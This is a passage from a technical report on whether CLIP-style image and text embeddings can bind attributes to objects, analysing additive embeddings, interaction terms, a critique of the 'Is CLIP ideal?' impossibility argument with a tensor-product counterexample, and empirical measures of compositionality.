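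The embeddings of the two scenes with a red cube add up to $r_1+r_2+b_1+b_2+c_1+c_2+s_1+s_2$, and so do the embeddings of the two scenes with a blue cube. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+\beta$ for an embedding $h$ and answers "red" if the result is positive. To get all four scenes right, its outputs would have to add up to a positive number for the red-cube pair and a negative number for the blue-cube pair. But the embeddings of both pairs have the same sum, so the outputs do too, and the probe gets at least one scene wrong.

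The information is present, but a linear probe can't read it directly. One probe can detect whether red comes first, and another whether the cube does. The cube is red when the two outputs match, but checking for a match amounts to multiplying them, which is not a linear operation.

In PUG:SPAR, a set of rendered animal scenes, the animals on the left were blue or grass-textured and those on the right were red or stone-textured. A probe could therefore predict an animal's colour from its position alone. To prevent this, Koishigarina and colleagues built a new version, PUG:SPARE, in which attributes don't depend on position. A position-tagged code would let a linear probe succeed on PUG:SPAR but not reliably on PUG:SPARE.

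Position tags don't help much with matching images to captions either. Suppose both encoders use the same eight tagged vectors, all of length one and at right angles to each other, with "left" in the image corresponding to "first" in the caption. If the red cube is on the left, the correct caption, "a red cube and a blue sphere", shares four terms with the image, and the swapped caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", shares two. If the image is mirrored, the correct caption shares none and the swapped one still shares two, so the wrong caption scores higher. When captions mention objects in an order unrelated to their positions, accuracy is 50%.

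In an object-level sum, each whole object has its own vector. The vector for "red cube" can be written as

$$u_{\text{red cube}}=r+c+m_{rc}$$

where $m_{rc}$ is the interaction term, and likewise for the other objects. The scene is now $r+c+b+s+m_{rc}+m_{bs}$ and its swap is $r+c+b+s+m_{bc}+m_{rs}$. They differ unless the interaction terms happen to cancel. Position plays no part, so a mirrored scene has the same embedding. If the vectors for all possible objects are linearly independent, which is possible whenever there are no more objects than dimensions, a linear probe can read off exactly which objects are present.

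The interaction terms could be arbitrary, with a separate vector memorised for every object, or they could follow a rule, such as a tensor product. Uselis and colleagues consider a simpler rule, which multiplies a colour vector and a shape vector component by component and adds the result to the plain sum.

### What decides between the right and the swapped caption

Suppose that the text encoder produces object-level sums. Let $t$ be the embedding of "a red cube and a blue sphere" and $t'$ that of the swapped caption, before scaling to length one. Every colour and shape vector appears once in each, so subtracting leaves

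$$t-t'=m_{rc}+m_{bs}-m_{bc}-m_{rs}$$

For an image embedding $x$, the difference in score is

$$x\cdot t-x\cdot t'=x\cdot(m_{rc}+m_{bs}-m_{bc}-m_{rs})$$

Only the text's interaction terms contribute to the difference between the two captions' scores. If there are none, the captions get the same score for every image, even if the image encoder records perfectly who has what.

The image needs interaction terms too. Write the image of the red cube and the blue sphere as $x_1=a+n_{rc}+n_{bs}$ and the image of the swapped scene as $x_2=a+n_{bc}+n_{rs}$. Here $a$ collects the image's colour and shape vectors, which both scenes share, and the $n$'s are the image's interaction terms. As shown earlier, the model can choose correctly for both images only if $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(t-t')$ is positive. The shared part $a$ cancels in this product:

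$$(x_1-x_2)\cdot(t-t')=(n_{rc}+n_{bs}-n_{bc}-n_{rs})\cdot(m_{rc}+m_{bs}-m_{bc}-m_{rs})$$

Scaling the vectors to length one barely changes this argument. If one caption vector is longer than the other, dividing by length lowers its score relative to the other's by nearly the same amount for both scenes.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the directions of these terms. Suppose the four colour and shape vectors are the same for images and text, have length one, and are at right angles to each other. Suppose also that every interaction term has length 0.5 and is at right angles to these four vectors and to the interaction terms for other objects. The squared length of a scene embedding is then $4+2\times0.5^2=4.5$, and the interaction terms contribute 11% of it.

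If image and text use the same interaction directions, the image and its correct caption have identical embeddings and a cosine of 1. The swapped caption shares only the colours and shapes, so its cosine is $4/4.5\approx0.889$. If the image's interaction directions are all at right angles to the text's, the correct caption also shares only the colours and shapes, and both captions score 0.889. The other cases follow in the same way:

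| Interaction terms | Correct caption | Swapped caption |
|---|---|---|
| None on either side | 1 | 1 |
| On one side only | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| On both sides, same directions | 1 | 0.889 |
| On both sides, cosine of 0.1 between matching directions | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| On both sides, at right angles | 0.889 | 0.889 |

In the last row, a linear probe could recover the pairing from either encoder's embeddings without error, but matching embeddings across image and text does no better than chance. A matrix that mapped the text's interaction directions to the image's would restore the gap between 1 and 0.889 without changing either encoder.

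A gap of this size would be more than enough for CLIP to tell the two captions apart. At CLIP's final temperature of about 0.01, a softmax over the two captions would favour the correct one by about 67,000 to one. If the interaction terms had a length of only 0.1, making up 0.5% of the squared length, the correct caption would still get a probability of 62%.

The case with directions at right angles could arise in a trained model. Trager and colleagues (2024) consider images and captions described by the same list of factors, such as object, style, background and colour. Suppose the probability of a caption is a product of terms that each match one factor of the caption to the same factor of the image. They prove that the image interaction terms must then have zero dot product with the caption interaction terms, though the interaction terms themselves don't have to be zero. So if a model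 learned to match images and captions one factor at a time, each encoder could still carry interaction terms that never affect the score.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) reports a similar measurement for spatial relations, comparing the direction that separates opposite relations in image embeddings with the direction that separates the corresponding captions. The cosine between the two was at most 0.079 in absolute value on every encoder tested. Ordinary phrasings scored between 0.48 and 0.56 at telling the relations apart, about as good as guessing, while the best direction within the part of the space that captions mostly occupy scored between 0.69 and 0.97. Spatial relations are a different problem from colours and shapes, but the result shows that image and caption directions can be nearly perpendicular in trained models.

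### Who eats whom

The same algebra applies to roles, with two participants (horse and grass) and two roles (eater and eaten) in place of colours and shapes. A sum of separate vectors for horse, grass, eater and eaten is the same for "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". If each of the four combinations of participant and role, such as horse-as-eater, has its own interaction term, the two sentences differ only in these terms. With the same lengths and angles as before, and no separate vector for the verb, the cosines are again 1 and 0.889 when the directions are shared, and both 0.889 when they are perpendicular.

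Word order can partly substitute for roles. In active sentences the eater comes first, so a linear probe can identify it from position-tagged vectors for "horse" and "grass". Passive sentences reverse the order. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ stand for "horse" in first and second position, $g_1$ and $g_2$ for "grass", and $A$ and $P$ for active and passive. "The horse eats the grass" is $h_1+g_2+A$ and "the grass is eaten by the horse" is $g_1+h_2+P$. The two sentences in which the grass eats the horse are $g_1+h_2+A$ and $h_1+g_2+P$. Both pairs have the same total, so no linear probe can identify the eater in all four sentences.

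## The claimed proof that a CLIP-like space cannot bind attributes

Exactly additive phrase embeddings cannot bind attributes to objects, but embeddings with interaction terms might. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Is CLIP ideal?*, arguing that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent both what is in a picture and which attribute belongs to which object, even with perfect encoders. If they are right, neither better data nor a better loss could fix the problem, because it lies in CLIP's geometry.

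### The conditions

Kang and colleagues study where ideal encoders could place their vectors, rather than what a trained model does. Their setting is deliberately simple, with no more object types than the space has dimensions and one representative image and text for each concept. Anything impossible in this setting would also be impossible in any richer one.

Write $i(x)$ for the embedding of an image of object $x$, $i(x_a)$ for an image of $x$ with attribute $a$, and $t(\cdot)$ for the embedding of a text. Condition 1 concerns content. An image must score higher with the name of an object it shows than with the name of one it doesn't (1.1):

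$$i(x)\cdot t(x)>i(x)\cdot t(y),\qquad i(x,y)\cdot t(x)>i(x,y)\cdot t(z)$$

Two images of the same object with different attributes must also be more similar than images of different objects (1.2):

$$i(x_a)\cdot i(x_b)>i(x_a)\cdot i(y)$$

Condition 2 concerns attributes. Changing an object's attribute must change its embedding (2.1), an image of an object with attribute $a$ must be closer to the text for $a$ than an image of the same object with attribute $b$ is (2.2), and exchanging the attributes of two objects must change the embedding of the scene (2.3):

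$$i(x_a)\cdot i(x_b)<1,\qquad i(x_a)\cdot t(a)>i(x_b)\cdot t(a),\qquad i(x_a,y_b)\cdot i(x_b,y_a)<1$$

Condition 2.3 is very mild. It involves no captions, so a model could meet it and still fail every word-swap test. Proving that even this condition is incompatible with Condition 1 would be striking. Kang and colleagues also argue, in separate lemmas, that Condition 1 conflicts with representing spatial relations and negation.

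### The two lemmas

Lemma 1 says that the embedding of an image with two objects must be the normalised sum of the embeddings of the two objects. To derive it, Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector $u$ that is as similar as possible to the two objects present and as dissimilar as possible to the other $M-2$ objects:

$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\; u\cdot\Big(i(x^1)+i(x^2)-\sum_{j=3}^{M} i(x^j)\Big)$$

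The best $u$ points in the direction of the vector in brackets, which equals $2\,(i(x^1)+i(x^2))$ minus the sum of all $M$ object vectors. If the object vectors are spread evenly enough to add up to zero, only the first part remains, and

$$i(x^1,x^2)=\frac{i(x^1)+i(x^2)}{\|i(x^1)+i(x^2)\|}$$

Lemma 2 adds attributes. Kang and colleagues read Condition 1.2 as saying that an attribute changes an object's embedding only slightly, so that $i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+v$ for some small $\delta$. Because of Condition 2.2, they argue, a large part of the change $v$ must point towards $t(a)$. They then make what they themselves call a strong assumption, that all of it does:

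$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

The number $p$ has to bring the vector to length one, so it depends only on $\delta$ and on the angle between $i(x)$ and $t(a)$. For two objects at the same angle to each attribute, such as a car and a ball with the colours red and black, $p$ is the same for both objects. Let $q$ be the corresponding number for attribute $b$. By Lemma 1, the scene is then

$$i(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

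Exchanging $a$ and $b$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two scenes have the same embedding and Condition 2.3 fails.

### Where the proof falls short

The conditions are inequalities, which many vectors can satisfy, but Lemma 1 replaces them with a maximisation and considers only the vector that maximises it. Showing that this vector breaks Condition 2.3 doesn't show that every vector allowed by Condition 1 breaks it. The quantity being maximised also doesn't reward distinguishing attributes, and it measures similarity to images of the objects, whereas Condition 1.1 is about their names.

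Many different scene vectors can satisfy the inequalities. Suppose the text vectors for the objects are at right angles to each other. A scene vector with a dot product of 0.6 with "cube", 0.6 with "sphere" and 0 with every other object satisfies the two-object part of Condition 1.1. Its components along "cube" and "sphere" account for 0.72 of its squared length. The rest of the vector, which accounts for the other 0.28, can point in any direction at right angles to the object vectors, and that direction could differ between a scene and its swap.

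The decisive step is Lemma 2, not Lemma 1. Lemma 1 describes an object-level sum, which can still distinguish swapped scenes if it contains interaction terms. Lemma 2 removes those terms by assuming that an attribute moves every object along the same direction $t(a)$ by the same amount $p$, which makes the embeddings decomposable. Condition 2.2 doesn't require this uniform shift, because it constrains only how far $v$ points towards $t(a)$ and leaves the other directions unconstrained.

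Kang and colleagues do consider departures from the assumption by adding a perturbation $\varepsilon$ to $p\,t(a)$. In their supplement, they draw $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution and vary its weight. The cosine between swapped scenes stays at approximately 1, so they conclude that the space still can't distinguish the scenes. But Condition 2.3 requires only a cosine below 1, and a cosine of approximately 1 can still be below 1.

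Random noise could separate the scenes. If each of the four combinations of object and attribute has its own noise vector, the noise is a set of interaction terms. In many dimensions, these vectors are nearly orthogonal. If the object and attribute vectors are too, the cosine between swapped scenes is about one minus the noise's share of the squared length (calculated for this report). A cosine near 1 would then mean only that the noise was weak. The simulation also leaves out structured perturbations, which depend on both the object and the attribute according to a rule. These matter most for CLIP, because its image and text encoders could follow the same rule.

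### A space that meets both conditions

A tensor product is one such rule, and it gives an explicit counterexample (constructed and checked here). Give every object a unit vector $\mathbf{x}$ and every attribute a unit vector $\mathbf{a}$, with all object vectors at right angles to each other and all attribute vectors likewise. Embed object $x$ with attribute $a$ as three blocks of numbers, one after another:

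$$i(x_a)=\big[\,\alpha\,\mathbf{x}\,;\;\gamma\,\mathbf{a}\,;\;\beta\,(\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{x})\,\big],\qquad \alpha^2=0.6,\quad \beta^2=\gamma^2=0.2$$

The squares add up to 1, so this is a unit vector. A scene is the normalised sum of its objects, as Lemma 1 requires. The text "cube" gets the vector $[\mathbf{x};0;0]$ and "red" gets $[0;\mathbf{a};0]$. A caption that states each object's attribute gets the same vector as the matching image.

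For two objects with different attributes, the sum has squared length 2. A scene and its swap share both objects and both attributes but neither of the tensor products, so

$$i(x_a,y_b)\cdot i(x_b,y_a)=\frac{2\alpha^2+2\gamma^2+0}{2}=0.8$$

The other conditions hold as well:

| Condition | Comparison | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, one object | image of a cube with "cube" and with "sphere" | 0.775 > 0 |
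| 1.1, two objects | image of a cube and a sphere with "cube" and with "cone" | 0.548 > 0 |
| 1.2 | red cube with blue cube, and with a red sphere | 0.6 > 0.2 |
| 2.1 | red cube with blue cube | 0.6 < 1 |
| 2.2 | red cube with "red", and blue cube with "red" | 0.447 > 0 |
| 2.3 | red cube and blue sphere, with the colours exchanged | 0.8 < 1 |

The second half of Condition 1.2 requires images of one object in two places to be more similar than images of two different objects. The construction meets this requirement too, because it ignores position and so gives both images the same vector. Adding a tiny component for position would make the two vectors distinct without violating any of the inequalities. The construction doesn't address the lemmas on space and negation.

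The construction also does more than Kang and colleagues require. An image has a cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0.8 with the swapped one, so the model passes the word-swap test. For a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, "red cube" scores 0.707 and "blue cube" scores 0.566. Every two-object scene meets the strict definition of binding, but these weights can fail with three objects. In a scene with a red cube, a blue cube and a green sphere, the absent green cube outscores the green sphere because there are two cubes. Setting $\alpha^2=0.25$, $\gamma^2=0.15$ and $\beta^2=0.6$ fixes this for all three-object scenes and still satisfies the conditions in the table.

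The construction also works when an attribute makes only a small difference, for example with $\alpha^2=0.98$ and $\beta^2=\gamma^2=0.01$. Kang and colleagues expect such small differences, so they could object that 0.6 is too low a similarity for two cubes that differ only in colour. With the new values, swapped scenes have a cosine of 0.99. At CLIP's final temperature of about 0.01, a softmax over the correct and the swapped caption would still give the correct one 73% of the probability.

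### The price in dimensions

With $M$ objects and $K$ attributes, the construction needs $M+K+MK$ dimensions. For three shapes and eight colours, that is 35. CLIP's 512 dimensions are enough for 21 objects and 21 attributes, which need 483, but not for 245 nouns and 115 adjectives, which would need 28,535.

A code needs fewer dimensions if its vectors only have to be nearly at right angles. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* assigns each object and each attribute a random vector of +1s and −1s, and represents a pair by multiplying its two vectors component by component. The product is another vector of +1s and −1s with the same number of dimensions, and products for different combinations are nearly at right angles. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated vectors of this kind, scaled to unit length, typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.04, well below the gap of 0.2 between the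 correct and the swapped caption in the construction above. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, and with the square of the number of objects in a scene.

An embedding built only from products would bind attributes to objects but fail to identify an image's content. In simulations of this code, the objects present all ranked above the absent ones at most 1% of the time, because a product resembles neither of its factors. Adding the object's own vector to each product solved this but halved the gap between the correct and the swapped caption. Content and binding share the vector's fixed length, so giving more of it to one leaves less for the other, but a single vector can hold enough of both.

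The same paper proves a more general result for its own version of the conditions. Every image must score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any other scene, by some fixed margin, and higher with the objects present than with those absent. In a space of $N$ dimensions, suitable vectors exist for scenes of up to $N/2$ objects, which is 256 for CLIP. For any set of objects, the vectors that give the correct ranking fill a region, so each arrangement of attributes can have its own point there, shared by image and caption. This construction is effectively a lookup table, and it shows that binding is geometrically possible without showing that a network could learn it.

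### What the argument does establish

Lemma 2 is correct for spaces without interaction terms, and trained models may be close to that case. Uselis and colleagues found that sums of concept vectors explain up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings of two-object scenes, and up to 71% for images. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* reports that in CLIP ViT-B/32, the embeddings of captions with swapped colours are 0.237 apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

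Lemma 1 also matches what Kang and colleagues observed in photographs. The more objects a photograph contains, the lower its similarity to each object's name, and beyond six to eight objects the similarity is about as low as it is for images of random noise. A normalised sum of $k$ orthogonal vectors behaves similarly, since its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$.

But Kang and colleagues' practical conclusion requires swapped scenes to have exactly the same embedding. They hold that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't remove the defect, and therefore propose a learned score that compares individual words with patches of the image. If the embeddings differ even slightly, the theorem doesn't rule out enlarging the difference through training.

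*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* bounds how far apart the embeddings of a correct caption and its swapped version can be. Suppose both have a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral caption, which lists the objects and colours without pairing them. Each then lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral caption, so they are at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. An image embedding has length one, so its scores for the two captions can't differ by more than that. If $\delta=0$, both captions coincide with the neutral one, which is the collapse that Kang and colleagues describe. For ViT-B/32, $\delta$ averages 0.112 and the limit averages 0.936, so the measured distance of 0.237 is only about a quarter of the limit. In all 18 models tested, the distance was between 25% and 35% of the limit. The construction above has a similar $\delta$ of 0.106 if the scene vector without its tensor products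 is used as the neutral caption, but its correct and swapped captions are 0.632 apart.

Uselis and colleagues dispute that recognising concepts inherently conflicts with recognising whole objects, and report models trained from scratch that do both. They attribute CLIP's failure to how it combines concepts into objects, which seems to vary between combinations instead of following a simple rule that both encoders could learn.

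## Measuring additive structure in text embeddings

The simplest test of additivity uses phrases that name one object with one attribute, such as "red cube". These phrases can't test binding, because with only one object there are no attributes to swap. But they can be used to measure the size of the interaction terms between attribute and object. If a caption's embedding is a sum of one embedding per object, only those terms distinguish the caption from one with the attributes swapped.

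### Ideal words on a small grid

Suppose four phrases have these made-up embeddings of three numbers each:

| | cube | sphere |
|---|---|---|
| red | (6, 7, 2) | (6, 3, 0) |
| blue | (2, 5, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |

The mean of all four is $u_0=(4,4,1)$. The two red phrases average (6, 5, 1), and subtracting the mean leaves the ideal word for "red", (2, 1, 0). With only two colours, the ideal word for "blue" is the opposite, (−2, −1, 0). The two cube phrases average (4, 6, 1), so the ideal word for "cube" is (0, 2, 0) and the one for "sphere" is (0, −2, 0). Adding the parts gives a reconstruction of "red cube":

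$$(4,4,1)+(2,1,0)+(0,2,0)=(6,7,1)$$

The true embedding is (6, 7, 2), which leaves a residual, called the interaction term, of (0, 0, 1). The residual for "blue sphere" is also (0, 0, 1), and for "blue cube" and "red sphere" it is (0, 0, −1).

The four squared residuals add up to 4. The squared distances of the four embeddings from the mean are 14, 6, 6 and 14, which add up to 40, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{4}{40}=0.9$$

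The missing tenth contains useful information in this case. The third number is 2 for "red cube" and "blue sphere" and 0 for the other two phrases, so a linear probe can separate the two pairs perfectly. In the reconstructions the third number is always 1, and no linear probe can separate them.

Trager and colleagues prove that these averages give the closest additive approximation, measured by total squared distance. Their result also allows weighted averages, so the vector for "red" could depend more on "red cube" than on "red sphere".

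### What each measure can miss

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is less impressive on a small grid than on a large one. If the embeddings were unrelated random vectors, the expected score on a grid of $n_1$ by $n_2$ phrases would be about

$$\frac{n_1+n_2-2}{n_1n_2-1}$$

because the ideal words have that share of the freedom needed to fit everything. For two colours and two shapes this is 0.67, for eight colours and three shapes 0.39, and for 115 adjectives and 245 nouns only 0.013. A stricter test predicts each phrase from the others. In the example, "blue cube" plus "red sphere" minus "blue sphere" gives (6, 7, −2) for "red cube". The third number is now off by 4 instead of 1.

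$R^2$ can also be high because one factor accounts for nearly all the variance. Uselis and colleagues construct an example in which $R^2$ is 0.991 even though the embeddings contain no information about one of two concepts. They correct for this by whitening the embeddings, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. This lowers $R^2$ to 0.564. Before whitening, they also discard all directions that linear probes for the concepts don't use. Whitening requires many more phrases than dimensions. It would place the four points of the example at equal distances from each other, so $R^2$ would drop to 0.67 however additive the original embeddings were.

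Concepts can be easy to read from embeddings even when $R^2$ is low. Uselis and colleagues also construct embeddings from which linear classifiers identify both concepts without error, although $R^2$ is only 0.32.

Another approach is to check whether differences are parallel. In the example, "red cube" minus "blue cube" is (4, 2, 2), and "red sphere" minus "blue sphere" is (4, 2, −2). Their cosine is 0.67, which suggests much less additive structure than the $R^2$ of 0.9 for the same four vectors. But cosine does not depend on length. If the step from blue to red were twice as long for cubes as for spheres, the cosine could still be 1, although the phrases would not form a parallelogram.

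Additive factors need not be at right angles to each other, because a parallelogram can be slanted. Uselis and colleagues measure how close they are to orthogonal by averaging the absolute cosine between ideal words of different factors, such as "red" and "cube". The average is 0 when the factors are orthogonal and 0.45 in the example.

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more general measure, the tree reconstruction error. The user specifies how each input divides into parts, and chooses a distance $\delta$ and a rule $*$ for combining vectors. An optimiser then searches for the part vectors $\eta$ that best reproduce the model's embeddings. For phrases with an attribute $a_i$ and an object $o_i$, the error is

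$$\text{TRE}=\min_{\eta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\big(f(x_i),\,\eta_{a_i}*\eta_{o_i}\big)$$

With addition and squared distance, the ideal words and the mean already give the best solution, and the error in the example is 1.

The rule must be restricted, because otherwise one could define it to return the right embedding for every pair, and every model would get a perfect score of zero. Plain addition can't record which attribute belongs to which object, so for scenes with two objects Andreas multiplied the two parts by different matrices before adding them.

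A low error can also come from embeddings that carry little information. Andreas trained pairs of networks to describe objects to each other in a code they developed themselves. Pairs whose codes had a low error tended to communicate worse, largely because many of those codes used the same message for every input. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for embeddings that are easy to decompose by dividing the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned attributes.

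In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) predict embeddings for unseen combinations of concepts and test the predictions by retrieval. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each labelled with three or four concepts such as location or film genre. For each of the 90 combinations of concepts, they averaged the sentence embeddings and predicted that average from the other 89. They checked whether the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction, and repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

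| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine but the worst retrieval, because its embeddings are all similar to each other and even a wrong prediction is close to the target. The same problem affects a comparison between the layers of SBERT, a sentence embedding model. In the last layer, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 for the real labels and from 0.83 to 0.49 for shuffled labels. Guo and colleagues conclude from the first drop that additivity declines there, but the advantage of the real labels over the shuffled ones grows.

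Retrieval also has a weakness, because it counts a poor prediction as correct if the prediction is closer to the right answer than to the alternatives. In the example, the poor prediction (6, 7, −2) is still closer to "red cube" than to any other phrase.

### Replacing captions with sums

The most practical test is to replace the original embeddings with the sums and see whether the model still works. Trager and colleagues did this with CLIP ViT-L/14 on two collections of photographs. MIT-States has 12,995 test images and 28,175 possible labels, one for each pairing of 115 adjectives with 245 kinds of object. UT-Zappos has 2,914 test images and covers 12 types of shoe in 16 states.

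The experiment compared three ways of labelling an image. With full captions, CLIP scored the image against "image of a [adjective] [object]" for every combination. With real words, it scored "image of a [adjective] object" and "image of a [object]" separately. With ideal words, it used one vector for each adjective and each object, averaged from the embeddings of the full captions. The dot product of an image with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the highest-scoring pair is the highest-scoring adjective and the highest-scoring object. For MIT-States, this takes 360 comparisons per image instead of 28,175, although computing the ideal words requires embedding all 28,175 captions once.

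| | Full captions | Real words | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, pair | 7.7% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| MIT-States, adjective | 16.2% | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| MIT-States, object | 47.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| UT-Zappos, pair | 12.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| UT-Zappos, state | 17.1% | 10.3% | 19.2% |
| UT-Zappos, shoe type | 55.7% | 51.0% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, removing the interaction terms improved accuracy. One plausible reason is that most of the 28,175 combinations never occur in the test set. With so many captions, an odd combination can score highest by chance, and averaging each adjective over 245 objects prevents most of these errors. On UT-Zappos, the full captions gave about 47 more correct pairs than the ideal words did, so the interaction terms there seem to carry some useful information.

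These results don't show that the sums are close to the original embeddings, since large interaction terms can leave the highest-scoring caption unchanged. But the gain of 3.8 points on MIT-States means the highest-scoring caption changed for at least 3.8% of the images, so CLIP's ranking of captions depends on the combination.

Trager and colleagues also used averaging to reduce bias. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and the background tends to mislead CLIP. With ordinary prompts, CLIP's accuracy was 84.4% on average but only 45.3% in the worst of the four groups. They put sentences about backgrounds, such as a forest or a beach, in front of each bird prompt and averaged the resulting embeddings. Average accuracy rose to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy to 64.6%. On CelebA, where CLIP must tell blond from dark hair without being misled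 by gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%. An earlier method, which removes the unwanted directions from the prompts and then calibrates the result, had reached worst-group accuracies of 68.8% on Waterbirds and 76.1% on CelebA.

Averaging over backgrounds helps because bird and background interact in the embeddings, and the average cancels part of that interaction. If the prompt embeddings were exactly additive, the step from "landbird" to "waterbird" would be the same with any background sentence and with none, so averaging would leave every decision unchanged. These gains are therefore not evidence of additivity.

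### When context changes a word

"Green house" is a useful hard case because "house" can change what "green" means. Trager and colleagues tested it with Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided by a CLIP-type text encoder. They computed ideal words from a grid of five colours and four objects, using the text encoder's output before its final projection. Adding the mean embedding to the ideal words for "green" and "house" produced pictures of green-coloured houses, since "green" refers to colour with most objects.

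They then gave all the weight to "house" when computing the ideal word for "green". Amplifying this version of "green" made the pictures look more like greenhouses. The meaning of an ideal word thus depends on which other phrases are in the grid, and anything specific to one combination ends up in the residual.

Large residuals should therefore mark phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. Trager and colleagues found larger residuals in grids that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" than in similar grids of ordinary phrases. Andreas tested the idea on word2vec-style vectors for two-noun phrases, using people's ratings of how literally each phrase follows from its parts. "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest reconstruction errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. The correlation between error and rating was −0.34,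 so the residual reflects idiomatic meaning only loosely.

Generated pictures also suggest that adding ideal words has limits. Adding a third ideal word for a setting worked for "on the beach" and "on a street", but not for "underwater" or "in a volcano". Trager and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and didn't score them.

### Networks with random weights

Before crediting training with additive structure, one needs to know how additive a network is without any training. Trager and colleagues repeated their measurements with a randomly initialised text encoder. They report how far the embeddings are from their additive approximation, and how far two embeddings typically are from each other:

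| | Residual | Distance between phrases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, trained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| MIT-States, untrained | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| UT-Zappos, trained | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| UT-Zappos, untrained | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The trained encoder is more additive when the residual is measured relative to the distance between phrases, clearly so on UT-Zappos. The untrained encoder has the smaller residual in absolute terms, but its embeddings are close together, which makes every error small. The ratios of residual to distance can't be converted into $R^2$ with confidence. Trager and colleagues describe both columns as averages of squared distances, but the residual in the last row is more than half the distance between phrases, which would be impossible for such averages. If the figures were ordinary distances, the trained encoder would still have the lower ratio.

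In their plots, phrases built from repeated words, such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house", formed rough parallelograms even in the untrained encoder. The words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" did so only after training, as did countries and their capitals. An untrained transformer gives each word piece its own random vector and then mixes the vectors. If the mixing is close to averaging, phrases that share a word will also share part of their embedding, even though the network has no information about what the word means.

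Guo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the language model BERT at several stages of training. Before training, the cosine between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.9884 with the real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, so they conclude that the embeddings didn't yet capture conceptual relationships. But cosine is nearly useless when all embeddings are almost identical. The right combination was already among the five nearest 44% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 90, and this rose to 48% after two million training steps. The 44% figure suggests that additive structure was there from the start, though it may again reflect the words more than their meanings, since sentences about the same concepts often share words.

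In 2024, Trager and colleagues separated the two influences in a controlled experiment. They trained a small transformer to predict a third symbol from two others, each with ten possible values. Over 20,000 training steps, they tracked the size of the interaction terms for all 100 inputs, counting only the directions that affect the prediction. They varied whether the two factors in the data were independent once the third symbol was known, because in theory this independence should make the trained embeddings additive. They also varied whether each factor had its own symbol, breaking that link by shuffling the 100 inputs so that neither symbol alone revealed the value of a factor.

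| Factors in the data | Each factor has its own symbol | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Roughly additive | Additive |
| Independent | No | Not additive | Additive |
| Not independent | Yes | Roughly additive | Not additive |

Training can therefore create additive structure that the symbols lack, and can also remove such structure when the data don't support it. The experiment used artificial data and a network with only 2.7 million parameters, so it doesn't show how much of CLIP's additivity arose in each way.

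A high additivity score for phrases like "red cube" is therefore weak evidence that CLIP learned to treat colour and shape as separate concepts. "Red" and "cube" are separate words, so a random encoder would produce some of the same structure. The score does show that training largely preserved this structure, and the third case suggests that training could have disrupted it. The evidence for learned additivity is stronger for "king" and "queen", because they have no word in common to carry their shared meaning.

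## Additive structure in image embeddings

Anyone can write a caption for each of the 28,175 adjective-object pairs in MIT-States, but many pairs have no photographs, and the training photographs cover fewer than 5% of the pairs. A photograph labelled "old clock" also shows a wall, a certain light and perhaps a hand, and this unlabelled content affects its embedding. CLIP's image and caption embeddings both lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere usually doesn't. This curvature may matter more for images, because their embeddings are also noisy and don't cover every pair.

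### Averaging photographs on a sphere

Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, adapted ideal words to images. To handle curvature, they find the point $\mu$ on the sphere with the smallest average squared angle to the training embeddings, and place a flat plane against the sphere there. An embedding $u$ at an angle $\theta$ from $\mu$ goes to the vector

$$v=\theta\,\frac{u-(\mu\cdot u)\,\mu}{\|u-(\mu\cdot u)\,\mu\|}$$

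A world map centred on one city works the same way if it shows every place at its true distance and bearing from that city. Vectors on the plane can be added freely, and the reverse step puts the result back on the sphere:

$$\text{Exp}_\mu(v)=\cos(\|v\|)\,\mu+\sin(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Berasi and colleagues reduce noise by averaging the plane vectors of all photographs with the same label, so that varying backgrounds tend to cancel. They give more weight to photographs that CLIP matches more closely to the label's caption. With one photograph per label, the vectors formed no regular shape. With 30, the averages for the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds formed a rough parallelogram.

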